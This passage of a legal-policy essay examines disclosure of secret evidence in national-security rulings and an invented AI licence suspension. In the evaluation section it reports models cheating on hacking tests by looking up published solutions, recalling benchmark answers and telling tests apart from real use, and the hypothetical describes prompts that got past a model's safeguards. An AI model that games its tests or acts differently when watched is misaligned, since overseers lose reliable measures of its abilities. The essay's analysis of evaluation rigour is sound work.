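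By then officials had written three assessments, covering the risk, LetterOne's submissions and the possible remedies. According to Farbey (2024) in *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, LetterOne saw none of them in any form until it sued. The government then disclosed gists, which it had formatted to look like complete original documents. Another judge, Jonathan Swift, criticized this, and government lawyers corrected the presentation.

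Swift also had the government explain the role of the National Cyber Security Centre, its technical adviser. Two of the center's experts, with 40 years of experience between them, had concluded that the alternatives to a sale would not reduce the risk "in any meaningful way." LetterOne received this explanation after it had sold Upp. Swift refused its request for the underlying documents.

LetterOne argued that if the government could safely provide gists during the lawsuit, it could have provided them before the decision. Farbey replied that *Bank Mellat* had not made the duty to disclose before a decision identical to the duty during a lawsuit. A minister must give the gist of the adverse case, but LetterOne had to show that the procedure was unfair, not just that a better one was possible. LetterOne knew the basic risk and that a sale was an option, and had argued against a sale.

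Farbey's reasoning is stronger on ownership than on the technical dispute. LetterOne knew who its owners were and could explain their powers, but it could not answer the experts' objections to its proposed controls because it had not seen those objections. Farbey thought corporate controls could not resolve the government's concern, since Russia might pressure the owners informally. If she was right, more technical detail would probably not have saved the deal. The missing details could matter much more in an AI case, where the agency's concern might be a particular safeguard.

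The court used closed material. Two special advocates represented LetterOne in the closed session, and Farbey wrote a closed judgment. She reached her conclusions on the open evidence and added that the closed material supported them. This resembles the *China Telecom* decision, except that independent lawyers could challenge the closed material, though nobody outside the closed hearing can tell whether that made a difference.

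LetterOne appealed only on compensation, having invested £143.7 million in Upp and sold it to Virgin Media O2 for less. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in November 2025 without looking at the closed material. The UK Supreme Court's *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2026) page lists a further appeal for hearing on November 10, 2026. That appeal also concerns only compensation, so it is unlikely to disturb Farbey's ruling on disclosure.

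An American company in LetterOne's position could claim a right under *Ralls* to see the unclassified evidence before the decision. LetterOne received only letters and meetings at that stage, but in court it had a lawyer who could read the secret evidence, which *Ralls* does not guarantee.

### Kadi II and the EU AI Act

The European Union's top court took its own approach in *Kadi II* (2013). The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he was on a United Nations list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The court held that the EU authorities must give him the reasons for the freeze, listen to his answer and, if he disputed the reasons, be able to support with evidence at least one that was enough to justify the freeze.

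The court can read secret evidence and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it isn't, and the authorities still refuse to disclose the evidence, the court ignores it. If the secrecy is justified, the court looks for a compromise, such as disclosing a summary, and considers whether the other party's inability to reply makes the evidence less convincing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar rule on unanswered evidence.

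Kadi won because the EU authorities had produced no evidence to support their allegations. Most of the reasons they gave were specific enough for him to answer, but once he denied the allegations, the authorities had to support them with evidence. A court applying this approach to an AI model would want the test results as well as a clear statement that the model had failed. It would have to assess those results without a special advocate, because *Kadi II* does not require one.

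The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. Article 78 protects trade secrets, source code and classified information that officials obtain under the Act.

The Act does not specify what access a model provider has to the Commission's file. Article 100 expressly grants file access to EU institutions facing fines under the Act, but Article 101, which covers model providers, leaves the detailed safeguards to separate implementing rules. Those rules must respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone access to their own file, subject to legitimate confidentiality and business secrecy. The provider therefore has a right to see its file, but the Act alone does not settle who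 may read a competitor's secrets in it.

The Commission's 2023 procedural rules for the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, offer a possible answer. They let a company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read confidential documents on agreed terms. But the rules were designed mainly for business secrets, and a national intelligence agency might refuse to put classified evidence in the Commission's file.

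### What special advocates say is wrong

Special advocates are among the system's main critics. Before the 2013 Act passed, almost all of them told the government that closed procedures were inherently unfair and that practical problems made them worse. They complained about the communication ban, late disclosure and the lack of any practical way to call their own evidence.

UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023) reports that the government promised more training, better support, a review of the communication ban and a database of closed judgments. In 2021, 33 special advocates described continuing problems in a joint submission to an official review by Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) notes that they had experience of every case under the 2013 Act.

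Ouseley's report appeared in November 2022. By April 2024 the government had not replied, and 25 special advocates, most of those in practice, refused new appointments until it fixed the defects. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports that they could not accept new work "in good professional conscience."

The government replied the following month, maintaining that the procedure properly balances fair and open justice with national security. Angus McCullough, a leading special advocate, wrote of his "profound disappointment" that the government had rejected some important recommendations (McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*). The government did adopt Ouseley's proposal to publish details of individual cases. The Ministry of Justice reported in June 2026 that courts had enough security-cleared staff to meet demand, but that does not address the shortage of support for the advocates.

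A dispute in January 2026 raised doubts about special advocates' independence. Rachel Toney was a special advocate for Abu Faraj al-Libi, a Guantanamo detainee who alleges that British intelligence was complicit in his torture. She was using files from an earlier, similar case to argue for more disclosure, and the judge had ruled in her favor. Government lawyers wanted the files back. On January 20, less than an hour after she objected to the removal of her own notes, officials, including one from the legal team opposing her, went through the safe in her office while she was away. They took files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop.

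Chamberlain found that the officials had not acted unlawfully, because Toney's office staff let them in and the officials had not seen her objection. He accepted that there were general security reasons to want the files back. But he identified five failings and found no basis for intelligence lawyers' suggestions that Toney had behaved improperly. The government returned the files in February, apologized for a "collective failure" and began writing new rules on handling such files.

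The incident also weakens part of the reasoning in *Tariq*, where the Supreme Court relied on the separation between the special advocates' support office and the government's other lawyers, though both belong to the same department. Chamberlain held that the support office should have resisted the collection much more firmly. An AI agency that recruits and pays its own special advocates and stores their files would create a similar conflict.

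### Whether a US agency could do this without Congress

A US agency could probably use special advocates in its own hearings. Due process sets a minimum, and an agency that controls its own procedures can offer more. It could hire outside lawyers with clearances, let developers choose among them, and add technical experts to the list. The Commerce Department would be especially free to do this for export licenses, because Congress exempted those decisions from most of the usual procedural requirements.

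An agency would still need legal authority to use secret evidence. Under *Greene v. McElroy*, it could not assume that authority just because it had added a special advocate. The agency would also depend on other agencies' cooperation, since the NSA can mark a report so that nobody may share it without permission. A later administration could also repeal the arrangement.

Congress would probably have to act to put special advocates in court. A judge can appoint an independent lawyer to assist, but the executive decides who gets a clearance and who can read the file. Under existing statutes, classified evidence in foreign-investment and supply-chain cases goes only to the judges.

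Congress has created similar roles. In 1996 it provided for lawyers with security clearances to represent permanent residents in a special deportation court, but barred them from revealing the classified evidence to their clients. In 2015 it provided for outside lawyers and technical experts to assist the court that approves intelligence surveillance, though they advise the judges and do not represent the target.

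An agency could also adopt the minimum disclosure required by *AF (No 3)* by regulation, with or without special advocates. It would then have to tell a developer which version of the model it tested and what dangerous result it found, or drop that ground for the denial. Agencies would resist a rule that sometimes made them abandon a well-founded denial, but they could limit the rule to suspensions of models already on sale. Without such a minimum, a special advocate would start work with engineers who could only guess what the agency had found.

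## A worked AI license denial with three kinds of withheld evidence

Suppose an agency wants to suspend a company's license for an AI model that thousands of businesses already use. Its evidence consists of a classified test of the model's hacking ability, a rival's confidential report of a flaw in the model's safeguards, and intelligence that a foreign state is trying to steal the model. The agency takes about six weeks to give the company enough information to contest the suspension, and it keeps its intelligence source and nearly all its test questions secret. The company, agency, licensing law and numbers in this example are invented.

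### What a model evaluation record contains

Testers keep a record of what they asked a model to do and how it responded. In a test of hacking ability, each task, or test item, might be a copy of a company network with a hidden file that the model has to steal. The threshold is the score at which the agency considers the ability dangerous.

| Entry in the record | What it shows | Reason to withhold it |
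|---|---|---|
| Test items and scoring program | What the model had to do and what counted as success | A developer could train the model on them |
| Model version and active safeguards | Whether the testers measured the product that customers use | Rarely any |
| Score, number of items and threshold | How far the result is from the line, and how certain it is | A developer could aim just below the threshold |
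| Attempts allowed per item | Whether the score measures reliability or the best of many tries | Rarely any |
| Tools, computing budget and prompting | How hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, which they call elicitation | The methods may help attackers |
| Transcripts | What the model actually did | A successful attack is a set of instructions for repeating it |
| Origin of the items | Why the testers consider them realistic | An item may copy a technique that spies learned from foreign hackers |

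Leaked items spoil a test even if the developer is honest, because they tend to end up on the internet and models train on internet text. But the reasons for secrecy apply only to particular entries in the record.

### How evaluations err in both directions

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found serious errors in well-known tests. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues examined tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One customer-service test counted some empty responses as successes, so an agent that did nothing scored 38 percent on the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that such flaws can raise or lower a score by up to 100 percent in relative terms. Their checklist reduced the overestimate in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, by 33 percent.

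Cheating can also inflate a model's test score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, reported in *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025) that models had looked up published solutions to hacking exercises. A score earned that way is poor evidence that a model could break into an unfamiliar network.

Other errors make a model look safer than it is. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated attacks against a corporate network and an industrial control system. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), they reported that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59 percent. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what an attacker could do by letting the model run longer.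 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability before release.

Both kinds of error can affect the same test. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. About 59 percent had serious defects that lowered scores, such as checks that rejected correct answers. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which raised their scores.

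Outsiders could examine most of these tests, but far fewer people can read a classified one, so its errors will probably last longer. Running it again with the same items and scoring program will repeat the same mistakes. An agency also has good reason not to let the developer run the retest, since the developer gains from a low score.

### Nuclear safeguards across a classification barrier

The government has already shared part of a classified subject with an AI company. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. It could not share weapons secrets with Anthropic's engineers, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its customers' conversations.

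Anthropic described the solution in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025). NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's technical staff could use. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that screens conversations, and tested it on several hundred artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use, it flagged some harmless conversations when events in the Middle East had people asking about nuclear weapons.

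NNSA told the engineers what to look for without explaining the physics behind it. A licensing agency could similarly withhold the flaw that a model exploited but tell the developer that the model took over industrial control software without human help, so the developer would know which behavior to block.

But NNSA and Anthropic wanted the same result and had more than a year to reach it. Officials defending a license denial have a reason to describe their evidence in the way that best supports the denial, so someone independent should compare their description with the original evidence.

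### The invented denial

Calder, an American developer, sells a model called Calder 5 to 30,000 businesses and earns $40 million a month from it. The law lets the AI Licensing Office suspend a license only if it finds that the model has a dangerous ability and that either its safeguards or the protection of its weights is inadequate. Because the Office can suspend the license only on these grounds, Calder has a strong claim under *Ralls* to the unclassified evidence.

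On day 1 the Office writes that it intends to suspend the license on day 45. It makes three findings:

- Calder 5 scored "above the threshold" on a classified government cyber test.
- A "credible industry source" got past the model's safeguards.
- A foreign state is trying to obtain the weights.

The Office has had the test result for six weeks, so it would struggle to claim the specific emergency that *Hesai* requires for acting first. It gives Calder the 45 days, and Calder agrees not to offer the model's cybersecurity features to new customers in the meantime.

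The letter covers everything the statute requires the Office to find, but it gives Calder almost nothing specific to answer.

### What Calder can argue from the score

The classified record shows that Calder 5 succeeded on 132 of 200 items, or 66 percent. The threshold is 60 percent.

Those 200 items are a sample of the attacks the testers might have chosen, and another 200 would probably give a somewhat different score. If the items are independent, so that succeeding on one does not change the chance of succeeding on the next, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 200, or about 3.3 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 59 to 73 percent.

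The threshold lies just inside that interval, so Calder can argue that the result is uncertain. It could not do so if it knew only that the score was "above the threshold," which could mean 61 percent or 95 percent. Calder needs only the score, the number of items and the threshold to make this argument, and none of them reveals an attack.

The Office can reply that Calder 5 is probably above the threshold, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 60 percent would score 132 or more only about one time in 20. Whether that is enough depends on the burden of proof, so a licensing law should specify whether the agency must show that the score itself exceeds the threshold or that the lower end of the interval does.

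More detail from the record would help Calder. Suppose it showed that the testers built 40 simulated networks and wrote five items for each. A model that succeeds on one item for a network will tend to succeed on others for that network, so the assumption of independence fails. With a correlation of 0.3 between items on the same network, the 200 items provide about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 56 to 76 percent.

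The testers also allowed up to ten attempts at each item and counted the item as passed if any attempt succeeded. If all items were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of 66 percent would mean that a single attempt succeeds only about 10 percent of the time. This difference would matter a great deal if officials had set the threshold using single-attempt tests.

Finally, Calder would only have to show that 13 of the 132 successes were scoring mistakes to bring the result below 60 percent.

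### Choosing what to disclose

The Office has six ways to let Calder answer the evidence.

| Measure | What it reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The findings, without the proof | Almost nothing |
| Unclassified summary | Selected facts, such as the score and model version | A few days of security review, and some risk to a source |
| Sample items | What kind of task the model faced | The testers cannot use those items again |
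| Expert access under a protective order | Trade secrets, to outside lawyers and experts only | About a week, and the risk of a leak |
| Cleared counsel, with a cleared expert | The classified original, which they may not discuss with Calder's engineers | Months, unless they already hold clearances |
| Neutral retest | A new result that neither side controls | About two weeks, computing time and unused items |

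**The cyber test.** The Office sends a summary on day 5 with the score, item count, threshold, attempts allowed and version tested. Calder's engineers immediately see that the testers used a version from two months before the launch. The summary also shows that the testers had switched off Calder's safeguards, which is appropriate here because the law considers a model's ability and its safeguards separately.

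A year ago, Calder arranged clearances for an outside lawyer and an outside engineer, who begin reading the full record on day 8. The engineer finds 14 items where the target computer crashed by itself and the scoring program recorded the crash as a break-in. If these count as failures, Calder 5 succeeded on 118 of 200 items, or 59 percent, which is below the threshold. The Office's scientists answer that the 14 items should be left out because the crashes denied the model a fair attempt. Leaving them out makes the success rate 118 of 186, or 63 percent.

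Sample items would probably not have exposed this problem. If the Office had declassified four items at random, the chance that at least one was faulty would have been only about one in four.

The evidence in the file is not enough to decide whether the 14 items count, so the Office orders a neutral retest. A national laboratory that had no part in the original test runs 200 unused items on the version customers have. Calder 5 succeeds on 129, or 64.5 percent, with an interval of about 58 to 71 percent if the items are independent. The threshold is still inside the interval, but a model with a true rate of 55 percent would score this high less than one time in 100. Calder's objections about the version and the crashes no longer apply, and the Office keeps its finding.

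**The rival's report.** Calder's outside lawyers and experts read the rival's prompts under a protective order by day 7. The rival says the prompts worked in 41 of 50 attempts. The Office confirms the report by trying the prompts on the current version, where they work in 38 of 50 attempts.

Calder's engineers get the prompts on day 10 under the protective order's exception for repairs. They fix the flaw by day 25, and the laboratory then tries the prompts and close variants 300 times without success. It needs that many attempts because repeated failures never prove that an attack is impossible. After 50 failures, the true success rate could still be about 6 percent, and an attacker who tried ten times would then succeed almost half the time. After 300 failures, the rate is probably no more than about 1 percent.

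The Office drops this finding. Other prompts may still get past the safeguards, but the Office has no evidence of any. The software the rival used to find its prompts stays secret because the Office never relied on it. If the Office had stated its reasons without disclosing the prompts, the flaw would still be there.

**The intelligence.** Nobody can retest an informant's report, so the Office writes a summary. It tells Calder that since last autumn a foreign state has sought the passwords of employees who manage the storage of Calder's weights. The summary omits the country's name and how the government knows. Even this could warn the foreign state if it leaked, but Calder needs it to protect itself. If the Office suspected a Calder employee of helping the foreign state, it could tell only the cleared lawyer or a cleared security chief who was not under suspicion.

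The intelligence agency refuses to show the original report even to Calder's cleared lawyer. The refusal does limited damage to Calder's case because the report proves only that someone wants the weights, and the law also requires proof that Calder protects them badly. The Office gets that proof from outside security auditors, who find that any of six administrators can copy the weights without a second person's approval. Calder can read the whole audit because the secrets in it are its own.

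### Calder in court

On day 45 the Office suspends the license because of the retest and the audit. It will lift the suspension once Calder requires two people to approve any copying of the weights. Calder says this change will take 60 days and cost it about $80 million in revenue. It sues in the D.C. Circuit, which hears such cases under the licensing law.

Calder's complaint about the secret intelligence report would probably fail because the audit and the published retest result support the decision without it, as the unclassified evidence did in *China Telecom*. The judges might still read the report in private to check that nothing in it helps Calder. The company's statistical argument is also weak, because courts defer to an agency's scientific judgment and the Office has answered the best objections with a new test.

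Calder has a better argument about the remedy. A suspension keeps customers from using Calder 5, but the weights stay on Calder's computers, where a spy can copy them just as easily. An agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and what it decided. The Office could answer that Calder serves its customers from nine outside data centers and that a suspension would let Calder delete the weights stored there. That would justify removing those copies, but not necessarily stopping all sales. The court might well send the decision back for a better explanation, and could do so without opening the classified file.

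If the Office had disclosed nothing beyond its first letter, Calder would probably win the right under *Ralls* to see the audit, the rival's report and any unclassified parts of the test record, but the suspension would remain in force in the meantime. A judge reading the classified record alone would see 132 successes and would have to find the 14 crashes in the computer logs without help. In the Ninth Circuit, Calder could also argue that the Office should have considered providing a summary or giving cleared counsel access. But under *Al Haramain*, Calder would have to show, without knowing about the crashes, that better access could have changed the result.

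### How the bills would handle Calder's evidence

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the most disclosure of the several bills and drafts in Congress that would affect a case like Calder's. The developer would receive everything the Secretary of Commerce relied on, apparently including the intelligence report. An emergency order would also have to describe the source of the danger "with reasonable particularity" and list any corrective action that could remove it, so Calder would learn at the start that it needed a second person to approve copying.

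The bill helps the developer less if the government's test is secret. If the Secretary has published methods for judging a risk, the Secretary must apply them in a technical assessment, which the developer can see at its hearing. A classified test, such as the benchmark under Executive Order 14409, is not a published method. The Secretary could therefore avoid this duty by keeping the methods secret.

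Evidence from private evaluators would cause fewer problems. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verification organizations, which would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, but a developer could not demand one.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The court could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on current facts.

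The FRONTIER Act would also bar officials from using other laws to avoid these rules. Neither an agency nor the President could restrict a covered developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except under this section. An export letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be unenforceable if it rested in substantial part on that ground. Commerce might try to avoid the restriction by citing a different danger, such as diversion to a foreign military.

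The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis. Companies could share information confidentially with the Center, which could not publish it without their consent. No government could use the information to regulate the activity of the company that supplied it. These protections would encourage Calder to share its test results.

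The same rule would work against Calder if a rival reported its flaw, because the ban protects only the company that supplied the information. The rival could make the report without risk to itself, and regulators could apparently still use it against Calder. The confidentiality clause does not mention protective orders. Showing the report to a few outside lawyers is probably not the same as making it public, but Congress should settle the point in the text.

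The U.S. Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a program of "standardized and classified testing" at the Energy Department. The program would also use blind evaluations and outside assessors, who could catch errors like the 14 crashes. It would give each participant a formal report. Calder could argue more if the report included the score and the item count than if it gave only a conclusion.

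Developers would have to take part in the testing and, according to Congress Docket, hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Releasing a model without complying would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day. The government could prove a violation without classified evidence because it would only need to show that the developer hadn't complied, whatever the test result. But handing over the weights would create another copy that a foreign state could steal.

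An older bill avoided the problem of a secret test by letting developers run it. Under the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which expired with the last Congress, the government would have designed the evaluation, and the developer would have run it and submitted the results. The developer would have known every item and could have trained its model to pass. If the government prohibited a release, it would have had to explain why and provide whatever technical feedback it considered appropriate. The developer could have requested another review and then appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, with a 90-day limit for each.

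The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before release (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, promises "model review processes" but does not mention classified evidence, confidentiality or court review.

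The bill would also ban any system with one or more of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Reason, which opposes the bill, argues that today's leading models already qualify under the sponsors' description. If so, Calder would gain little from seeing the test record. It could dispute whether 66 percent is reliably above 60 percent, but even a score of 40 percent would show that the model can hack into computers.
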